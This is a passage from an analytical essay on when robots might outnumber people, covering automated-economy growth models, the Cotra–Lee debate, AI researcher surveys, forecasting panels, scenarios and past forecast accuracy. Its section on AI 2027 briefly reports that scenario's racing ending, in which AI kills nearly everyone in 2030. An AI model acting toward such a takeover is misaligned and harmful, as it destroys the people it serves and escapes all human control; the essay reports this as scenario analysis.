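Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what a fast-growing economy would need. Energy production takes longest to double, since the industry is already large and power stations require a lot of capital. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, energy production doubles in 2.4 years, doubles again 1.4 years later, and reaches eight times its present level after about five years. With construction delays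 of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3. Without delays, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

In a simpler version of the model, investors use part of national output to start a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The whole economy doubles in about five years if they commit 13% of output each year, and in about twelve years even if they commit only 0.1%.

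### Faster methods

The 2017 tables describe factories designed for human workers paid American wages. In the third part of the series, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that an automated firm wouldn't need. He also assumes that AI brings average plants closer to the standard of the best, and that firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Machines that last 30 years are a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because after a few years they are a tiny part of the total. Binder made a similar case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in his interview with Moorhouse.

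Binder also considers production methods from as far back as 1947. Since then, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but increased the capital needed for each unit of output, so the economy's self-reproduction rate has more than halved. If robots made labour cheap, a mill with many workers and little machinery could again be the better choice. He estimates that combining old and new methods would give a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

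This estimate is less reliable than the one-year figure. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their older counterparts, and nobody has run a factory that mixes 1947 methods with robots. The effect of using flimsier equipment is also hard to estimate without studying individual machines.

New technology could make doublings faster still. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, a solar-powered economy can't copy its panels in less than ten days. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. Binder describes a solar grid built to last only one year, using thin panels that no company yet makes at scale, and calculates that the grid and the factories that make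 it could double in ten days to a month. This limit is based only on energy. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might grow more slowly.

### From 10 million robots to 8.3 billion

The doubling time has a large effect on the date at which robots outnumber people. Going from 10 million capable robots to 8.3 billion takes log₂ 830, or about 9.7 doublings:

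| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date, if there are 10 million at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Binder's changed methods | 5 years | 2035 |
| 1 year | Forethought's estimates, and close to Binder's central case | 10 years | 2040 |
| 2 years | close to Binder's case with consumption | 19 years | 2050 |
| 3.5 years | solar power, delays and consumption | 34 years | 2064 |
| 6 years | the latest doubling of the world's robots | 58 years | 2089 |

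Building 10 million capable humanoids by the end of 2030 would require production at or beyond what Denain and Rivière consider the likely limit, so the dates are probably too early. An experience curve would make them earlier still. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the whole increase takes 4.3 years, compared with 9.7 years if every doubling takes a year.

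The calculation also assumes that the number of robots grows in step with the rest of the economy, which is unlikely to hold over so many doublings. Robots make up 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In an economy the size of America's today, about $30 trillion a year, that share would pay for 14 million robots annually and maintain a growing stock of perhaps 16 million. At the same proportions, 8.3 billion robots would require an economy roughly 500 times as large, with 500 times the steel mills and power stations.

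People who wanted more robots would presumably spend a larger share of output on them. At Binder's price, 8.3 billion robots would cost $250 trillion, roughly one year's output of an economy eight times the size of today's United States. Robots could therefore outnumber people sooner than steady doublings imply, but only if people chose to build robots rather than more houses or factories.

### Chip factories and customers

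All these models assume that every industry can expand at the required pace. A commenter on the first part of Binder's series objected that chip production might not. The most advanced chips depend on a complicated industry with long lead times, and extra money may not speed it up enough. Chips might limit the fourth doubling even if they didn't limit the first. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the capital in his model, even with pessimistic costs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by starting more factories. He also suggested that manufacturers could expand production of less advanced chips more easily.

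Binder's reply would be right if money were the only constraint. But an input-output table shows how much an industry spends on equipment, not whether its supplier can double production in a year. In the tables, lithography machines such as ASML's are a small part of a larger industry. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that the tables could hide a bottleneck in this way. Less advanced chips would probably be enough for a robot's motors and sensors, but running its AI on such chips would take more chips and electricity.

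Another reader asked who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. In Binder's model, most of the output goes into building more factories, so rapid growth doesn't require consumption to grow as fast. Investors would still expect their factories to produce something valuable eventually. Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would require output to grow tenfold or more, which could take as few as 3.3 doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants or on rivalry between governments.

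Some tasks may also continue to need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that these tasks would restrain explosive growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers held it back, and he expects AI developers to have automated the last tasks by then.

### Whether general AI would bring capable robots

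The most important assumption is that general AI can do both office work and physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to operate a robot. A remote mechanical engineer, for instance, must understand how objects move and fit together. He adds that machines have long been physically capable of skilled work. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and provides no sense of touch.

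But people use remote-controlled machines mainly where they can't go, and seldom where the machines would have to compete with human workers on speed or price. An amputee also has a lifetime of experience handling physical objects. Binder's examples therefore don't show that robots could do every job in a supply chain cheaply enough to sustain rapid growth.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a stricter version of the same question. Cotra, now at METR, asks when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their robots could maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every person died. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as repair one another. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within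 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main argument is that robots aren't economical if they are unreliable and hard to repair, for example if a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory. He also gives the example of the delivery-robot company Starship, whose small robots already seemed to work well when he visited six years before the debate. The company had grown considerably since then, but its robots still weren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and thin profits.

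Rapid growth would make short-lived robots more acceptable than Lee implies. Owning a robot for a year costs roughly its price times the sum of the economy's growth rate and the rate at which robots wear out. At Binder's growth rate of 0.79, a robot that lasts one year costs only about twice as much per year as one that lasts ten, because most of the ten-year robot's cost is the growth its owner gives up by not investing elsewhere. But a robot that lasts one month costs about 14 times as much. Robots would have to last many months, though perhaps not many years.

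Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know how to deal with the problems of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these tasks while the specialists are still there. She also expects AI to become better at learning unfamiliar work by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where demand is high, than for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, her argument relies on robots being general enough to learn almost any job.

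The forecasts differ less on the speed of scaling than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. If makers started with 10,000 robots, reaching 100 million would take about 13 doublings, so Lee's estimate implies a doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is similar to Binder's result. Lee's dates are later mainly because he doesn't think a suitable prototype is close. Cotra thinks robots lack capable minds more than capable bodies, so she expects better AI to make many existing designs useful. She also considers it possible that very advanced AI will invent tiny, partly biological machines and never need humanoids.

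Robots could outnumber people long before AI became self-sufficient. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and pay people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. He thinks an AI-run economy might still need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be present at each mine or broken cable. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough. If Lee is right, the industrial explosion could slow once those people were fully occupied, even if there were billions of robots.

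Both named evidence from robotics that would change their minds. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency to come later if general-purpose robots failed to improve over the next couple of years. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The rapid rise in humanoid shipments in 2026 is only weak evidence against his view, because few of the machines do factory or warehouse work.

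## What experts, forecasting panels and scenario writers expect

Cotra and Lee have both thought carefully about what self-sufficient AI would need, yet their median dates for it are at least forty years apart. Researchers have asked hundreds or thousands of people related questions through surveys and forecasting panels. The results can show how widely opinions differ, whether they are changing, and how much the answers depend on how the question is worded, but not who is right.

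### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Their main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so the definition requires capable robots as well as software.

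AI Impacts asks a separate group, chosen at random, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It then combines the answers to each question and reports the year in which the probability reaches 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

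In eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports its dates.

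The date by which researchers see a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation has hardly moved. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey, reports that date as 20 years away, or about 2036. In the 2023 survey, it was 2037. The 10% date for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey was 2027.

Musk's larger prediction is that AI will exceed the combined intelligence of all people by about 2031, eleven years before the date by which researchers gave even odds of a machine that beats people at each task. The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of such a machine, and a 60% chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly right. According to that argument,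 technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did most research.

Researchers were more cautious about particular jobs. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants moved later, and only the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023. Some delay is unavoidable, because a researcher who expected a machine to master a task by 2022 has to choose a later date if it hasn't. But it is odd that researchers moved the endpoint 14 years earlier while moving most of the steps later.

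### Why similar questions got dates decades apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, or come very close. Yet respondents' dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 56 years apart in the latest one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, while the world stayed normal for another two generations.

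Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference, but they suggest some possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider four particular jobs and then name one they thought would be among the last that machines could do. This probably brought hard cases such as surgery to mind, which may have made respondents less confident. Those asked about "every task" may have thought instead of AI's general progress.

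*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers another explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some may have considered adoption anyway, since people often call a job automated only after the workers have gone.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability at each. In 2023, respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two answers, one near 2040 and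 the other near 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the shift was probably real because both surveys asked the question both ways.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that combining the answers also takes judgement. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. If 40% of respondents put the chance this century at almost zero, the other 60% would have to average 83% for the overall figure to reach 50%. Dates far in the future also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In the 2023 survey, the date for automating all occupations was 93 years away, but half the respondents were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. The dates for occupations are therefore less reliable than the other set.

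### Who replied, and who didn't

For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, then excluded people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, down from 15% in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the project describes the topic only in general terms in its invitation and pays respondents so that enthusiasts don't dominate the sample. In 2023, women still replied only about two-thirds as often as researchers overall. They expected less extreme outcomes, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

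A more serious gap is that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Their staff also seem to hold different views from other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers can see unpublished results, but their pay and status depend on rapid progress, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

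The survey's answers were also more than 18 months old on publication. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that general AI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Over half of all respondents thought it would still need a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, which is far less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed. Even in a random sample of this size, the 22% could be off by about eight percentage points.

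### Panels and open forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, surveys a standing panel instead of drawing a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, and compares the specialists' answers with the public's.

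*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for general AI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines general AI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that it existed. Multiplying that by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance by that year, so headlines that give 2050 as the experts' even-odds date overstate the panel's confidence.

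The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The difference must come from who answered or from how the institute asked, including its requirement that most panellists agree. Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched events best. Someone almost certain that progress will be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

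*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% assuming that AI had begun to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that they mainly doubted AI would become that good at research soon, but thought a threefold speed-up unlikely even if it did.

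Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, publishes a combined forecast that changes as people update their estimates. On 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the arrival of "weakly general AI" at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The weaker question requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with people trying to expose the machine, score highly on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car when given suitable hardware and written instructions.

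The assembly requirement makes the second forecast more relevant to robots than most forecasts of when general AI will arrive. But a machine could build one model car in a demonstration and still be too slow, fragile or expensive for a factory. The date could also fall well after machines are able to pass, because somebody has to run all the tests on one system and companies have little to gain from building model cars.

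AI Futures Project runs a yearly forecasting survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the 2025 survey gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Participants volunteered, and people who follow a group known for predicting early dates are likely to predict early dates themselves.

| Who was asked | What must happen | Physical work included | Even-odds date |
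|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's participants, 2025 | AI beats people at every cognitive task | no | 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes the stricter set of tests | one assembly task | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | yes | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | no | 2050, if before 2100 |
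| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | yes | 2098 |

The dates that include physical work are not all later than those that don't, so who answers and how the question is put seem to matter at least as much as definitions. The groups also differ in a consistent direction. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the institute's experts in 71% of forecasts, and the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

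None of these questions is about when robots will outnumber people, though Denain and Rivière announced a series of Metaculus questions on the future of robotics when they published their study in April 2026. The dates in the table are for what machines can do, and the number of robots also depends on how fast factories can build them. Suppose that machines can do every task in 2042, that 10 million capable robots exist by then, and that the number doubles every year, as in Binder's central case. Robots would then outnumber people around 2052. If each doubling took six years, as the most recent one did, that would happen around 2100.

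### What a scenario can and can't show

Survey respondents can give a date without explaining how the event would come about, but scenario writers have to say what happens first, what it makes possible and who decides to do it. If a scenario includes a robot factory, for example, the writer has to explain where its machines and parts come from. This can expose a missing step that a respondent who only writes "2042" never notices.

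Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen but easier to believe. If a scenario has seven steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all seven happen is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a higher probability, even though the suspension could also have happened without an invasion.

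The same arithmetic is not a strong objection to an endpoint, because many paths can lead to it. A particular account of how robots come to outnumber people may have a 1% chance of being right in every detail, even though the outcome itself is likely. Estimating the probability of the endpoint would require adding up the probabilities of all the paths to it, including those nobody has imagined.

### AI 2027

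The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research:

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps with programming | 1.5 times as fast as without AI |
| January 2027 | A model that never stops training assists researchers | about 3 times |
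| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of an AI outperform the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of an AI outperform the best human AI researchers | about 50 times |
| End of 2027 | AI far exceeds people at all cognitive work | faster still |
| 2028 | AI directs the conversion of car factories, which go on to make about a million robots a month | |

By September 2027 in the story, the AI researchers make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A leak then forces a choice between racing on and slowing down, and the scenario has an ending for each. In the racing ending, the United States and China both let AI run special economic zones full of robots, partly because each fears that the other will build a more powerful army. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. Robots would then outnumber people mainly because so few people were left. This would fit the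 wording of Musk's prediction, although he was describing a benign scenario.

*AI 2027* projects production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 and people run the factories. *AI 2027* reaches its higher figure about two years earlier, though it includes other kinds of robot. If all 12 million were humanoids of the design in Denain and Rivière's study, building them would take 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times current world output. *AI 2027* assumes that a superintelligent planner would remove such shortages within months, which is a much stronger assumption than that car factories have enough space.

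If the scenario's robot output reached a million a month at the end of 2028 and then doubled every year, and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass the human population around 2038. So in the scenario, AI far exceeds human ability about a decade before robots would outnumber people, if people survived. Musk's dates for the two events, 2031 and 2041, are also about ten years apart.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors later compared the scenario with events, first putting actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and then at about 75%. Stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 to match would put superhuman AI at all cognitive work in mid-2029 at the lower pace and around the end of 2028 at the higher one. But they could check only the early part of the scenario, in which benchmark scores, computing and revenue grow much as they had before. The scenario's dates depend mostly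 on what happens after AI takes over research, and nothing that happened by 2026 tests whether AI-run research would make progress 50 times faster.

When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median date for its key events was already about a year later than the story's, and his co-authors' medians were later still. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, gives a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He describes the effect of AI on AI research as one of the largest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens when capable researchers far outnumber the chips available to them.

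### AI as a normal technology

Alexander also estimates a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. If it lasts ten years from his median of 2034, AI would be doing half of knowledge work in the mid-2040s. This estimate doesn't include physical work.

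In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish three stages: inventing methods, developing useful products, and a slower period in which people learn to use those products while organisations, customs and laws adapt. Rapid progress in AI research directly speeds up only the first stage.

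Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. A company that gives its staff an AI system but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions may likewise gain little.

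Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported good results, but outside researchers found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations have good reasons to introduce AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and that regulators often require them to. Developers also cannot always find the mistakes in a laboratory. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and the company that grew out of that project opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in one city in 2020. Each stage of road testing had to be safe enough to justify the next.

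Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio, while the public's median forecast is 10%.

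Alexander replies that AI is already spreading faster than the personal computer did by almost every measure. Computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, so a faster technology might take ten. A more fundamental objection is that general AI could plan the reorganisation, train the staff and write the safety case, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign factories. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change.

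Because of that last point, the reasons for slow adoption apply more strongly to Musk's prediction about robots than to his prediction about AI. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly, but eight billion robots would have to work in homes, on building sites and near children, where a mistake can injure someone. An automated economy in empty desert would avoid many of these obstacles, though someone would still have to permit it and pay for its first factories.

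In a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* writers agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until something much closer to full general AI appeared, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that will happen soon, and slow adoption of the systems of 2024 or 2026 can't settle that question.

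### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical model to compare two extreme cases. In the Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In the Agent World, AI can completely replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more copies of it as needed. Sytsma presents the two cases as limits on what might happen, not as predictions.

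Sytsma's model, like Charles Jones's, links the growth of technology to the number of researchers. Human population growth limits that number in Tool World. In Agent World, investment in computing adds AI researchers, as well as AI workers that produce goods. Sytsma ran many simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how many AI agents a given amount of computing can support.

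Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Sytsma variously gives the average size of Agent World's economy in 2045 as three, 3.6 and nearly four times Tool World's. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make it about twice as large after 20 years, and 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The average ratio is higher because growth was explosive in a few simulations, some of which ended with an economy thousands of times larger. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew faster because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing.

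The two most important inputs are how many agents a unit of computing can support and what share of output people invest in computing. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's advantage reaches at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045. Partial automation brings much smaller gains. Aghion and his co-authors found a similar threshold.

Sytsma assumes that people have made the agents safe and can deploy them without major transition costs, so he leaves out most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider important. Yet average growth in his Agent World is only 4–6% a year, which doubles the economy in 12 to 18 years. In Binder's central case, an automated economy doubles in less than a year. The estimates differ partly because Sytsma averages over 20 years, during much of which people still do most of the work, while Binder starts with robots that can do every job and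 assumes that all output is reinvested.

The model therefore allows for a world where AI can replace any worker and growth still looks fairly ordinary for two decades. It can't predict when general AI will arrive, because Sytsma specifies in advance what AI can do in each world, and it combines all AI labour without counting robots. For the more restrained Tool World to be the better choice, its advantages outside the model, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk.

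## How accurate long-range forecasts have been, and what improves them

Nobody can score today's scenarios for many years, but researchers have graded hundreds of older predictions. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% for one physicist's predictions to 76% for a set of military forecasts. Much of that gap comes from which forecasts they chose and how they graded them.

### Inventions expected by 2000 and weapons expected by 2020

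In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each on a five-point scale, and about 45% passed. The judges gave high marks to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

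Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they expected to agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, penalizes such overconfidence. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance and got 45 right would average 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how hard these innovations were to forecast.

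About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Kay (1998) observes in *The future is not what it used to be* that the Hudson Institute expected far more change in materials, transport and medicines than happened, and that only electronics moved faster than past trends implied. Some of the predicted inventions that never appeared, such as fully automated grocery stores, were possible but unwanted.

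*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five works written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If robots resemble the physical technologies, forecasts of their spread deserve less trust than forecasts about AI software.

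The 76% also reflects a lenient standard. A forecast counted as correct if anyone in the world had demonstrated a tested system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Humanoid robots already meet that standard. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, left out vague statements and assessed the forecasts two years before their target date. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

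Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and others, in which only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones. Fye's study required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within a margin of 30% of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded only if the event came between 2014 and 2026, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. The studies used different forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people can often foresee what will happen without knowing when.

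*A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviews fifty years of American predictions about manufacturing. It finds that the technologies meant to integrate factories in the 1980s fell short of expectations, while the internet spread much faster than expected in the 1990s.

### Political forecasts 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for testing political experts, mostly on questions that events settled within five years. For Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, he returned to some longer forecasts that he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 cases where a border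 might change or a region might secede. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Question | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the average rate | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Always giving the average rate is hard to beat, because it uses the true frequency of change over those 25 years, which no one knew in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it easily, giving an average chance of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of these forecasts, puts these specialists' ability to rank nuclear risks over 25 years at 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

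These results are good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a chance. A proliferation expert in 1997 could also compare countries that had weapons programmes with countries that had already built a bomb. No country has ever had more robots than people, and the stock of humanoids has to grow more than 100,000-fold for robots to outnumber people worldwide.

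### Vague predictions and remembered successes

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to test people who weren't famous for being right about the future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to mark predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

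| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, leaving out ambiguous ones | Right about technology itself | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how machines would affect the economy or culture. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same pattern in older American predictions. Fewer than half of those predictions had come true or were coming true. A robot majority requires both capable machines and billions of buyers, so forecasting one partly involves the kind of prediction that people get wrong more often.

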